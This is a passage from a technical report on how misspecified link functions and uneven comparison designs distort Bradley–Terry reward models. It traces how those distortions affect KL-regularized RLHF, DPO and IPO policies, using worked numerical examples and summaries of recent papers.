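A wrong link can also cause an order error, even with unlimited labels and annotators who all agree on the rewards. Suppose the link is probit and four responses have true rewards of 0, 1.7, 3 and 3.4. Annotators compare the response at 1.7 with the one at 0, the response at 3.4 with the one at 1.7, and the response at 3 with the one at 0. These comparisons form a tree, with exactly one path between any two responses, so the fit can match every observed preference rate:

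- The response at 3.4 scores g(1.7) + g(1.7) = 3.07 + 3.07 = 6.13.
- The response at 3 scores g(3) = 6.61.

The worse response gets the higher reward because probit stretches large differences more than small ones, so one long step adds more to the reward than two short steps of greater total length. The training loss does not reveal this error, because the fitted probabilities are exactly right for every pair in the data. Testing on held-out pairs of the same kinds does not reveal it either.

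Heavy-tailed noise produces the opposite error. In the running example, suppose annotators compare A with B, B with C, C with D, and A with E. Under Cauchy noise, D scores 3 × 1.10 = 3.30 and E scores 2.47. With a 10% lapse rate instead, D and E score almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.65.

Directly comparing the two misordered responses corrects their order, and under probit very few such comparisons are enough. If annotators compare the responses at 3.4 and 3 once for every 200 comparisons of each of the other pairs, the win-rate conditions put them close to the right order, and any higher frequency makes the order correct. The pair with the wide reward gap has a nearly certain outcome, so it has little influence on the fit and a little contrary evidence outweighs it. In the Cauchy example, ordering D and E correctly takes about one direct comparison for every ten of each of the other pairs.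 These figures assume enough labels to make sampling noise negligible.

The choice of comparisons also affects real reward models. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy, compared with 78% for SHP, 75% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74% for HH-RLHF. The paper measures how well each training set covers the differences between responses that matter in the test. SHP covered them best and gave higher accuracy than the two safety-oriented datasets, although its reward margins were the smallest. Differences in subject matter could explain most of the accuracy gaps without any link error, but poor coverage also leaves the fit with few direct comparisons to correct a wrong link.

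### Equal match-ups preserve the order

Order errors from a single wrong link cannot occur if every response meets the same mix of opponents. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from one distribution, in which response j has probability q_j > 0. The weight w_ij is then proportional to q_i q_j, and the win-rate condition for response i becomes

Σ_j q_j σ(r̂_i − r̂_j) = Σ_j q_j F(r_i − r_j).

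The sums can include j = i, since that adds q_i/2 to both sides. Let H(t) = Σ_j q_j σ(t − r̂_j) and B(t) = Σ_j q_j F(t − r_j). Both functions increase with t, and neither depends on i. The condition is H(r̂_i) = B(r_i), so

r̂_i = H⁻¹(B(r_i)),

which is an increasing function of the true reward. The fit can therefore have a scale or shape error but not an order error. Comparing all pairs equally often is the special case in which every q_j is the same.

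B(r_i) is the response's average win rate against the common pool of opponents, known in voting theory as its Borda score. The left-hand side of the condition shows that the fitted rewards follow the order of the Borda scores whether or not a single link exists. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with this result and describe RLHF as implementing the Borda voting rule. The single-link assumption makes the Borda order the same as the true order.

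An uneven pool preserves the order of the fitted rewards but can greatly change their relative spacing. In the example with rewards of 0, 2 and 4, if the lowest response makes up 98% of the draws and the others 1% each, the fitted rewards are 0, 3.77 and 8.60. These are more than a third of the way from the equal-design values to the single-pair values. Filling the pool with near-copies of one response has the same effect. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that copies can affect rankings even when Bradley–Terry holds, but only through sampling noise, which shrinks as votes accumulate. If the link is wrong, copies can change the gaps between fitted scores in a way that more votes don't correct.

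The proof also depends on maximum likelihood. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) reports that a departure from Bradley–Terry of order 1/√n, where n is the number of items, is enough to make Bradley–Terry and Borda rankings disagree. The rankings can't disagree when the model is fitted by maximum likelihood to equal match-ups, so this result applies to other estimators, such as the spectral methods that Makur and Singh analyse, or to unequal match-ups.

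### Linear rewards and the link-violation theorem

The tables and proof above don't apply directly to most preference datasets, in which each response appears only once and only the reward model's features connect the comparisons. For these datasets, a different result gives conditions under which a wrong link causes only a scale error. Ruud proved a version for choice models in 1983, and Li and Duan extended it in *Regression Analysis under Link Violation* (1989).

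Suppose the true reward is linear, r(y) = w·x(y), where x(y) is a list of numerical features of the response y and w is a list of weights. Let z be the first response's features minus the second's, so that annotators prefer the first response with probability F(w·z). The theorem requires z to have an elliptical distribution centred at zero, meaning its density is constant on ellipses (ellipsoids in higher dimensions), as with a multivariate normal. The Bradley–Terry fit over linear rewards then returns c·w for some positive constant c.

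The proof takes three steps:

1. For an elliptical distribution, the average of v·z among comparisons with the same value of w·z is proportional to w·z, whatever the candidate weights v. Call this average k(w·z).
2. The label depends on z only through w·z. The part of v·z that varies while w·z stays fixed therefore carries no information about the label and acts as pure noise in the prediction.
3. The logistic loss is convex, so adding noise to a prediction cannot reduce the average loss. The weights kw do at least as well as v, and the best weights must be a multiple of w.

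To find c, let t = w·z be the true reward difference. The factor c solves

E[t σ(ct)] = E[t F(t)].

The table gives the solution when t is normal with mean zero.

| Standard deviation of true differences | c, probit link | c, 10% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.63 |

For probit, the factor is about 1.7 at ordinary spreads and never exceeds π/√3 (about 1.81), so a developer could treat it as a constant. But lapses have the greatest effect on pairs with an obvious winner, so c keeps falling as the spread increases, and the standard deviation of the fitted differences cannot exceed about 3.6 however large the true differences are. If a developer replaces a batch of near-equal pairs with easy ones, the reward scale shrinks even though the annotators are no more careless.

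It is uncertain how well the conditions hold for language models. The last layer of a reward model is linear, and some developers train only that layer on fixed features, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* did in its test of four datasets. But features that record whether a response refuses or contains code take only a few discrete values, so their differences are not elliptically distributed. Filtering also matters, because discarding pairs with similar scores changes the distribution of z.

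The order-reversal example does not contradict the theorem. Scoring four responses separately is the same as using a linear reward with one yes-or-no feature per response, and with only three kinds of comparison, the feature differences between compared responses are far from elliptical. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect mostly scale error from a linear reward model trained on broad, unfiltered comparisons, but it does not guarantee this for the responses to a particular prompt.

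### When annotators have different utilities

The results so far assume one true reward that all annotators share. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, each user has their own utility u between 0 and 1 for each response and follows Bradley–Terry exactly, preferring y to y′ with probability σ(μ(u(y) − u(y′))), where a larger μ means more consistent choices. The goal is to maximize average utility. The paper defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. This report calls that ratio "utility distortion" to distinguish it from the distortion curve.

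They prove that if each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a utility distortion below

(μ/2) × (1 + e^(−μ))/(1 − e^(−μ)).

For μ = 4, which makes a user's most certain preference 98%, the bound is 2.07. The proof uses a small minority of users who get utility 1 from response a and 0 from the others, and a majority who get a tiny utility from every response except a. The logistic curve flattens at large differences, so the minority's strong preference affects the win rates less than proportionally. With the groups balanced so that every pair of responses splits 50–50, the comparisons don't reveal that a has about twice the average utility of the others.

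The loss comes from the curvature of the link and remains even when the link is known. If each person's preference probability were linear in the utility difference, the average win rate would depend only on the difference in average utility, and comparisons would rank responses correctly.

For RLHF without a KL penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove that the utility distortion is at most the square of the bound, 4.3 at μ = 4. With a limit on the KL divergence, it can grow exponentially in μ. Their example has three responses. At μ = 10, it works as follows:

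- One user in 5,000 gives utility 1 to b and 0 to the others. Everyone else gives 1 to c, 0.1 to a and 0 to b.
- The response c appears in the comparison data about 22,000 times as often as a or b.
- Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often, at 0.0245% against 0.0223%, because of its few devoted supporters. Almost all the comparisons involve c, so b gets the higher fitted reward.
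- The reference policy almost never produces c, so the KL limit leaves little choice except between a and b. RLHF moves towards b, although the average utility of a is about 500 times as high.

The example requires comparison data made up almost entirely of a response that the model hardly ever produces. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged the role of this mismatch but left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference policy.

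In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, who include Nika Haghtalab, an author of the original paper, study that case for RLHF with clipped rewards. They conclude that the exponential loss results from the mismatch and is not a basic property of RLHF. In a representative range of KL penalties, the utility distortion grows roughly as μB, where B bounds the log of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. When the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order μ, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

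The two sets of results are compatible. The reply is more relevant to a developer who collects comparisons from the model being trained, while the exponential result is more relevant to one who reuses an old dataset or one from other models. Gölz and colleagues also show that if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently, the utility distortion of RLHF can be unbounded even for a fixed μ. Uneven pairing also caused the order reversal under a shared reward.

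We can learn little about ordinary populations from worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose a method that gives different answers to different groups of users. They prove that it brings a group's utility distortion close to 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows. They also tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with comparisons simulated from the ratings. The average utility distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method that seeks a policy no other permitted policy beats on average. Both figures are modest, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible answers to a prompt.

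### Cyclic preferences

Some preference data fit no link. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. With any increasing link, red would need a higher reward than blue, blue a higher reward than green, and green a higher reward than red, which is impossible.

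If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry assigns all three colours the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair instead of 67%. If the data omit the comparison of red with green, the fit matches both remaining pairs exactly but predicts that 80% of people prefer red to green, when only 33% do. Replacing the logistic function with another curve would change the 80%, but the prediction would still be above 50%.

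Preferences can also rule out a single link without forming a cycle. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank the colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats red 3–2 and red beats green 5–0. Under a single link, blue would therefore have the highest reward and would beat green at least as often as red does, but it beats green only 3–2. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives red the highest reward, because red wins 7 of its 10 match-ups and blue wins 6. A probit fit to the same comparisons also gives red the highest reward, so putting red above blue is not specific to the logistic function.

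## Predicting the KL-regularized policy from a distorted reward

A developer who runs KL-regularized training on a fitted reward r̂ is aiming for the exponential tilt of that reward:

π̂(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Ẑ,

where Ẑ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To predict the effect of a wrong link, we can put r̂ into this formula and compare the result with π*, the tilt of the true reward r.

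A sufficiently flexible DPO model learns the same policy, because DPO uses the same logistic loss. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) proves that DPO can beat RLHF when the policy is flexible enough to represent the true reward but the reward model is not. That advantage does not extend to link error, which affects both methods.

The running example here assumes that annotators compared every response only with A. Each fitted reward is then the distortion curve's value at the true reward. These values are 0, 1.67, 3.76, 6.61 and 10.36 under the probit link, and 0, 0.89, 1.68, 2.28 and 2.65 under a 10% lapse rate.

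### Scale error and the KL coefficient

Suppose the fitted reward is cr(y) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we divide by Ẑ, and exp(cr/β) equals exp(r/(β/c)). Training on the scaled reward with coefficient β therefore has the same optimum as training on the true reward with coefficient β/c.

The careful annotators from the first section gave rewards of 0 to 8 instead of 0 to 4. At β = 1, the policy would produce E 57% of the time at a KL divergence of 2.16, compared with 20% and 0.72 with the original annotators. Setting β to 2 would restore the original policy exactly.

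Since the labels do not determine the unit of reward, a value of β means little without its reward model. A developer who copies β from another project may get a policy that moves much more or less far from the reference policy, even if both groups of annotators follow Bradley–Terry. Setting a KL budget avoids this problem because, as Kallus points out, the optimal policy at a fixed budget stays the same when all rewards are multiplied by one positive number or shifted by a constant for each prompt.

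### Shape error as a local change of β

The tilting formula adds the fitted reward gap between two responses, divided by β, to the log of their probability ratio under the reference policy. If the fitted gap is m times the true gap, the resulting probability ratio is the one the true reward would produce with coefficient β/m. For two responses with nearly equal rewards, m is approximately the slope of the distortion curve at that reward. A shape error therefore has the same effect as a KL coefficient that varies with the reward.

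The table gives this effective coefficient for neighbouring responses in the running example. The correct value is 1 for every pair.

| Link and β | A and B | B and C | C and D | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Probit, β = 2.72 | 1.63 | 1.30 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Lapse rate 10%, β = 1 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.66 | 2.74 |
| Lapse rate 10%, β = 0.647 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.77 |

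Changing β multiplies a whole row by the same factor, so no choice of β can set all four entries to 1. The β values 2.72 and 0.647 bring the KL divergence back to 0.72, the same as for the correct policy. Under probit, the retuned policy still separates the bad responses too weakly and the good ones too strongly, while with lapses it does the opposite.

The same problem arises between prompts. A second prompt has the same reference probabilities, but its true rewards are only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With the true reward and β = 1, the KL divergence on this prompt is 0.039. The probit curve is almost straight over such a short range, with a slope of about 1.6, so a coefficient of 1.64 gives the right divergence. The first prompt needs 2.72. If the developer uses 2.72 for both, the divergence on the second prompt is 0.014, about a third of what it should be, and the objective rises by 0.030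 over the reference policy instead of the possible 0.037.

A lapse rate causes the reverse problem. The correct value is 0.647 for the wide prompt and 0.89 for the narrow one, and using 0.647 for both raises the divergence on the narrow prompt to 0.076, about twice what it should be. Light-tailed noise thus shifts optimization towards prompts whose responses differ greatly in quality, and heavy-tailed noise shifts it towards prompts whose responses are similar in quality.

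This does not show up in a KL budget averaged over prompts. For the two prompts under probit, the correct average divergence is 0.379, and β = 2.68 matches it, but the divergences on the individual prompts are then 0.74 and 0.014 instead of 0.72 and 0.039. An auditor would have to check the divergence on each prompt, preferably grouping prompts by how much their responses differ.

### The loss in the regularized objective

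A natural measure of the damage is the regularized objective J with the true reward in it. Shi and colleagues use this measure, as do Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. Since J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*) for any policy π, as the proof of the tilting formula showed, the loss from training on r̂ is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = β KL(π̂‖π*).

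This difference is the regret. The identity holds exactly no matter what produced π̂, such as a wrong link, too few labels or a training run that stopped early. Hong and colleagues likewise stress that the true reward defines the optimal policy even when the learner's model cannot represent that reward.

To relate the regret to the reward model, let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the reward error. The distorted policy is then a tilt of the correct one, π̂ ∝ π* exp(e/β). Let π_t ∝ π* exp(te/β) be the policies in between, which run from π* at t = 0 to π̂ at t = 1, and let K(t) = log E_π*[exp(te/β)]. The calculation has three steps:

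1. Substituting the tilt into the definition of KL divergence gives KL(π̂‖π*) = K′(1) − K(1).
2. Integrating by parts turns this into the integral of t K″(t) from 0 to 1.
3. The second derivative K″(t) is the variance of e under π_t, divided by β².

The regret is therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t Var_{π_t}(e) dt.

If the errors are small compared with β, the variance hardly changes along the path, and the regret is approximately

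Var_π*(e) / (2β).

Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Steered Not Stirred*. For weak tilts, where β is large, KL(π*‖π̂) is Var(e)/(2β²) plus terms of order 1/β³, with the variance taken over the reference policy. They take the divergence in the opposite direction, but the two directions agree to leading order.

Because the loss is quadratic, halving a small reward error cuts the regret to a quarter. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses this curvature to show that the number of labels needed for a small regret ε grows like 1/ε, where earlier analyses gave 1/ε². The result assumes the model can represent the true reward and that the link is right. More labels do not shrink the part of e that comes from a wrong link.

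The integral also gives a worst-case bound. The variance of any quantity is at most a quarter of its squared range, so if R is the gap between the largest and smallest reward errors on a prompt, the regret on that prompt is at most R²/(8β). This bound assumes only that the reward error is bounded. Heavy-tailed errors are not, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against them (the next section covers extreme rewards).

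With a 10% lapse rate and β = 1, the approximation predicts a regret of 0.10 for the running example, and the exact regret is 0.08. Under probit, it predicts 2.15, but the exact regret is 1.19. The approximation assumes errors well below β, and the probit error on E is 6.36.

It also matters where an auditor measures the variance. In the lapse example, using the variance under the reference policy would give 0.034, less than half the true regret, because the largest error is on E and the reference policy produces E only 2% of the time. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a bound that accounts for this. If the auditor measures the error on responses drawn from a distribution ρ, then

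regret ≤ C × Var_ρ(e) / (2β),

where C is the largest value of π_t(y)/ρ(y) over all responses and all points on the path. When ρ is the reference policy, C is 10.1 in the lapse example and the bound is 0.35. This is safe but loose.

Dandapanthula and colleagues designed their method for judges that are accurate on typical outputs and badly wrong on a few rare ones. Link error can follow this pattern, since it is often largest on responses much better or worse than usual. In their simplest example, though, the judge ranks the rare bad outputs above the good one, so stronger optimization makes the policy steadily worse. A pure shape error cannot have this effect, because π̂ and π* both converge on the same best response as β falls towards zero.

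### Fixed β and fixed KL budget

The next table shows the full effect on the five responses. The objective uses the true reward and a coefficient of 1 in every row, whatever β the developer used in training.

| Reward | β in training | A | B | C | D | E | Mean true reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.074 | 0.151 | 0.274 | 0.298 | 0.203 | 2.40 | 0.72 | 1.68 |
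| Probit distortion | 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.084 | 0.901 | 3.88 | 3.38 | 0.50 |
| Probit distortion | 2.72 | 0.112 | 0.156 | 0.224 | 0.255 | 0.253 | 2.38 | 0.72 | 1.66 |
| Lapse distortion | 1 | 0.123 | 0.223 | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.086 | 1.94 | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| Lapse distortion | 0.647 | 0.049 | 0.144 | 0.328 | 0.333 | 0.146 | 2.38 | 0.72 | 1.66 |

At β = 1, the probit distortion puts 90% of the probability on E and loses most of the achievable objective. The lapse distortion keeps the policy too close to the reference, but the loss is much smaller. Retuning β to give the correct KL divergence reduces the regret from 1.19 to 0.02 under probit and from 0.08 to 0.02 with lapses, so scale error accounts for nearly all the loss under probit and about three-quarters of it with lapses.

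The probit policy at β = 1 has a much higher mean true reward than the optimal policy. Its objective is low only because the penalty subtracts one unit of reward for each unit of divergence. Optimizing the true reward with β = 0.28 would give the same divergence of 3.38 and the same mean reward, to two decimal places. The distorted reward therefore moves the policy too far from the reference policy for β = 1, but achieves nearly the highest mean reward possible at that divergence. How much harm the extra divergence does depends on the reason for the penalty. If the reward model is unreliable on responses that are rare under the reference policy, a divergence of 3.38 could be dangerous in ways that the true rewards in this example do not capture.

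The policies still differ when their divergence is the same and their mean reward is nearly the same. The retuned probit policy produces A, the worst response, 11% of the time instead of 7%, and also produces E more often. The retuned lapse policy produces A and E less often and C and D more often. For a developer who mainly wants to avoid the worst answers, the retuned lapse policy is therefore better than the optimal policy and the retuned probit policy is worse, although the two retuned policies have almost equal objectives.

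The previous section showed that when all pairs are compared equally often under probit, the error in the fitted rewards is mostly in their scale. At β = 1, these rewards give a divergence of 1.86 and an objective of 1.39. Dividing the rewards by 1.775 brings each one within 0.02 of its true value and almost eliminates the regret.

### When retuning β is not enough

How much reward does a shape error cost at a fixed KL budget? For a small budget κ, the answer is a correlation. When β is large, the tilt changes each response's probability by a factor of about 1 + (r̂(y) − m)/β, where m is the mean fitted reward under the reference policy. The mean true reward then rises by Cov(r, r̂)/β, and the KL divergence is Var(r̂)/(2β²). Choosing β so that the divergence equals κ gives

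gain in mean true reward ≈ corr(r, r̂) × sd(r) × √(2κ),

with the correlation and standard deviation taken over the reference policy. The true reward has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the correlation is the share of the possible gain that the distorted reward keeps. It is 0.986 for the probit distortion and 0.993 for the lapse distortion in the running example, which is why shape error costs so little there. For stronger tilts, Sargood and colleagues give an exact formula in which the gain is the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and the ratio π̂(y)/π_ref(y).

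The loss is greater when one response is far better than the others and the link cannot represent how much better it is. Suppose the reference policy produces responses with true rewards of 0, 4 and 10, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and annotators answer at random 10% of the time. If they compare the two better responses only with the worst one, the fitted rewards of those two are 2.65 and 2.94. With a KL budget of 1, optimizing the true reward gives a policy that produces the best response 31% of the time and has a mean true reward of 4.09. Optimizing the distorted reward reduces these to 9% and 3.30, and no choice of β raises the mean true reward without exceeding the budget.

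The correlation is still 0.94 in this example, but the policy achieves only 78% of the possible gain. A high correlation under the reference policy is therefore reassuring only for small budgets. Adding comparisons between the two better responses would help more than retuning. If annotators compared that pair as often as the others, the fitted rewards would be 0, 2.15 and 4.45, and the mean true reward at the same budget would be 4.06.

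Kallus proves a general bound on the error that remains at a fixed budget. Let d be the smallest root-mean-square distance between the true reward and a·r̂ − b over responses from the reference policy. The factor a must be positive and the same for all prompts, but the constant b can differ between prompts. The average absolute difference between the two policies' response probabilities is at most C·d for some constant C. If the fit has only a scale error, d is zero and the policies are identical. In the running example, d is 0.18 for the probit distortion and 0.12 for the lapse distortion, compared with a standard deviation of 1.05 for the true reward. Because a is the same for all prompts, d also increases when prompts need different values of β.

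The theorem has several conditions:

- Each prompt has finitely many possible responses, and the reference policy gives each one either zero probability or at least some fixed ε.
- The KL budget is tight enough that a policy choosing only the highest-reward responses would exceed it. This must hold for the true reward and for every reward the learner might fit.
- The model class contains the optimal policy, and the rewards it implies are bounded.
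- The comparisons cover the pairs of responses that the reference policy would produce.

The first condition limits the bound's practical use. Language models assign an extremely small probability to any particular paragraph-long answer, so ε would be tiny, and the theorem gives no numerical value for C.

Kallus also tests DPO at fixed budgets, so a scale error cannot explain the results. The simulated annotators choose according to the shifted logistic links that forced choices can produce. In the first experiment, with ten possible actions, 1,000 comparisons and a budget of 0.2, DPO earned less true reward as the shift grew. The largest shift corresponds to c = 6 in the earlier notation, three times the value in the forced-choice example. A flatter link also makes the labels less informative, which could account for some of the loss, but a method in the same paper that estimates the link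 from the data lost much less.

The second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on simulated preferences for 5,000 prompts, using an existing reward model as the true reward. DPO again did worse as the link moved away from logistic. Because there were only four runs, Kallus recommends reading this result qualitatively. It suggests that a severe shape error can reduce reward in a real language model, but it does not show how much a milder error would reduce it.

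### Slow training under a compressed reward

The calculations so far compare optimal policies. Policy-gradient training, the usual way to approach the optimum, may end well short of it because developers commonly stop after a few passes through the prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the speed of training depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the fitted reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt. If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, the gradient is small and stays small for a long time.

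They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the initial policy's reward variance, averaged over training prompts. The bound holds for both the true reward and the fitted one. Halving every reward difference divides V by 4, which raises the bound by a factor of about 1.6. In the running example, V is 1.10 with the true reward, 0.65 with the lapse distortion and 5.35 with the probit distortion. Other things being equal, the lapses raise the bound by 19%.

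To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the existing reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of response pairs, all labelled by ArmoRM. They made a sixth with a deliberate shape error by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. After putting all the rewards on one scale, they used each to train the language model Pythia-2.8B.

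| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, but the true reward rose significantly more slowly with it than with the less accurate models. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so the exact values mean little.

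Accuracy still mattered in longer runs. Policies trained on some learned reward models outperformed those trained on the true reward in the first couple of epochs, but their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. A developer who chooses the reward model with the fastest early progress may therefore choose one that exaggerates reward differences or is inaccurate.

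The equivalence between reward scale and β also doesn't extend to training speed. Doubling the reward gives the same optimum as halving β, but the resulting objective and its gradients are twice as large. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, a developer who lowers β to compensate for a compressed reward therefore corrects the optimum, but training is still slower than with the uncompressed reward.

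In DPO, lowering β can keep the policy closer to the reference instead of letting it move further away, because β multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence from the reference policy reached 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at β = 0.0005 the model hardly moved. Kruzhilov shows that the same factor of β appears in the gradient for any link, including probit, so changing the link does not remove the problem. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW partly hide the effect, but it returns when β is small enough.

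## Handling near-certain preferences and extreme rewards

If the fitted rewards are finite, exponential tilting leaves some probability on every response that the reference policy can produce, for any β > 0. But when annotators nearly always prefer one response to the other, the fitted reward gap can be so large that the less preferred response keeps almost no probability. The fitted gap becomes infinite if their preference is unanimous.

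### Unanimous preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from an objective that covers both RLHF and DPO. The policy produces a response y, which competes with a response y′ from a fixed policy μ. The objective is

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that annotators prefer y and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ gives the log-odds and Bradley–Terry holds, the average of Ψ over opponents is the reward of y minus a constant. The optimum is then the usual tilted policy.

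Log-odds have no upper limit, so if annotators always prefer y to y′, the reward gap under Bradley–Terry is infinite. Dividing that gap by the KL coefficient β leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy never produces y′, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic.

Unanimous labels are common, even though real unanimity may be rare. If 80% of annotators prefer the better response, three labels all favour it 51% of the time, and five labels 33% of the time. A typical preference dataset has one label per pair, so every pair is unanimous. The loss for such a pair is −log σ(d), where d is the fitted reward gap. This loss keeps falling towards zero as d grows, so no finite gap maximizes the likelihood.

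Scores can also become infinite when a whole set of responses is compared. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, restate a condition due to Zermelo and Ford. Finite Bradley–Terry scores exist only if, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. An undefeated item violates this condition, and its score goes to infinity.

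In the running example, suppose annotators compare each of the ten pairs of responses ten times. About 1.5% of such datasets have no finite fit if the true link is logistic, compared with about 40% if it is probit, because the worse of two neighbouring responses wins less often under probit. Light-tailed noise therefore makes the fit fail more often, and it also stretches the reward gaps when the fit succeeds.

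A reward network shares its parameters across responses, which usually prevents infinite scores for single items. But if the network ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all its rewards always lowers the loss. The scale then depends on when training stops and on any penalty on the parameters. If gradient descent can freely adjust the reward gap between two responses, that gap grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it.

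Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects standard RLHF in practice. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit, although early stopping can replace some of it. In one test, they gave DPO three possible responses and one preference label for each pair, with no cycle. It converged to always producing the undefeated response at every β they tried. They also report that DPO pushes the probability of a response that never wins towards zero. This second problem is likely more widespread, since a small dataset contains many responses that appear once and lose.

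### IPO and its costs

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), makes Ψ the identity function, so that the policy maximizes a probability of winning instead of its log-odds. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as ordinary KL-regularized RLHF with a different reward, the response's average win rate against the reference policy. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so IPO can multiply the odds between two responses by at most exp(1/β).

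If two responses start out equally likely and one is always preferred, the IPO optimum produces the preferred one with probability σ(0.5/β). This is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, whereas DPO's optimum produces it 100% of the time at both values.

Like DPO, IPO needs no separate reward model. Its loss for each labelled pair is

(log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β))².

The IPO loss pulls the winner's log-probability margin over the loser, measured relative to the reference policy, towards a finite target of 1/(2β). If annotators judge an isolated pair many times, the margin that minimizes the loss is (2p − 1)/(2β), which is linear in the preference probability p. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) builds its training method on IPO for the same reason, arguing that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL term.

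However, IPO does not recover the true reward, even when the logistic link is right. It introduces a shape error because a response that already wins nearly every comparison can barely raise its win rate by getting better. If annotators follow Bradley–Terry and the opponents come from the reference policy, the average win rates of A to E are 0.31, 0.51, 0.70, 0.84 and 0.92, so the step from D to E is less than half the step from A to B.

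IPO lowers the mean true reward only slightly in the running example. With β at 0.152, which gives the correct KL divergence of 0.72, the IPO policy produces E 15% of the time instead of 20%, and its mean true reward is 2.38 instead of 2.40. The loss is larger when one response is exceptional. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 4 and 10 and a KL budget of 1, IPO produces the best response 10% of the time instead of 31%, and the mean true reward falls from 4.09 to 3.34. This is about as bad as the effect of the 10% lapse rate.

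The loss has other weaknesses:

- It sets the same target for a close pair as for an obvious one. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes, this exaggerates small differences and shrinks large ones. Averaging over many labels and opponents would correct the targets, but a flexible model with one label per pair can fit each target separately.
- *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still give the loser a higher probability than the winner. This happens when the reference policy favours the loser by a factor of more than exp(1/(2β)), or 148 at β = 0.1. Any method that stays close to a reference policy can have this result, but a fixed target makes it certain for such pairs.
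- *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss, like DPO's, controls only the ratio between the two responses. Both can lose probability to responses outside the dataset.
- The derivation assumes that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution, which is untrue if developers pair a strong model with a weak one.

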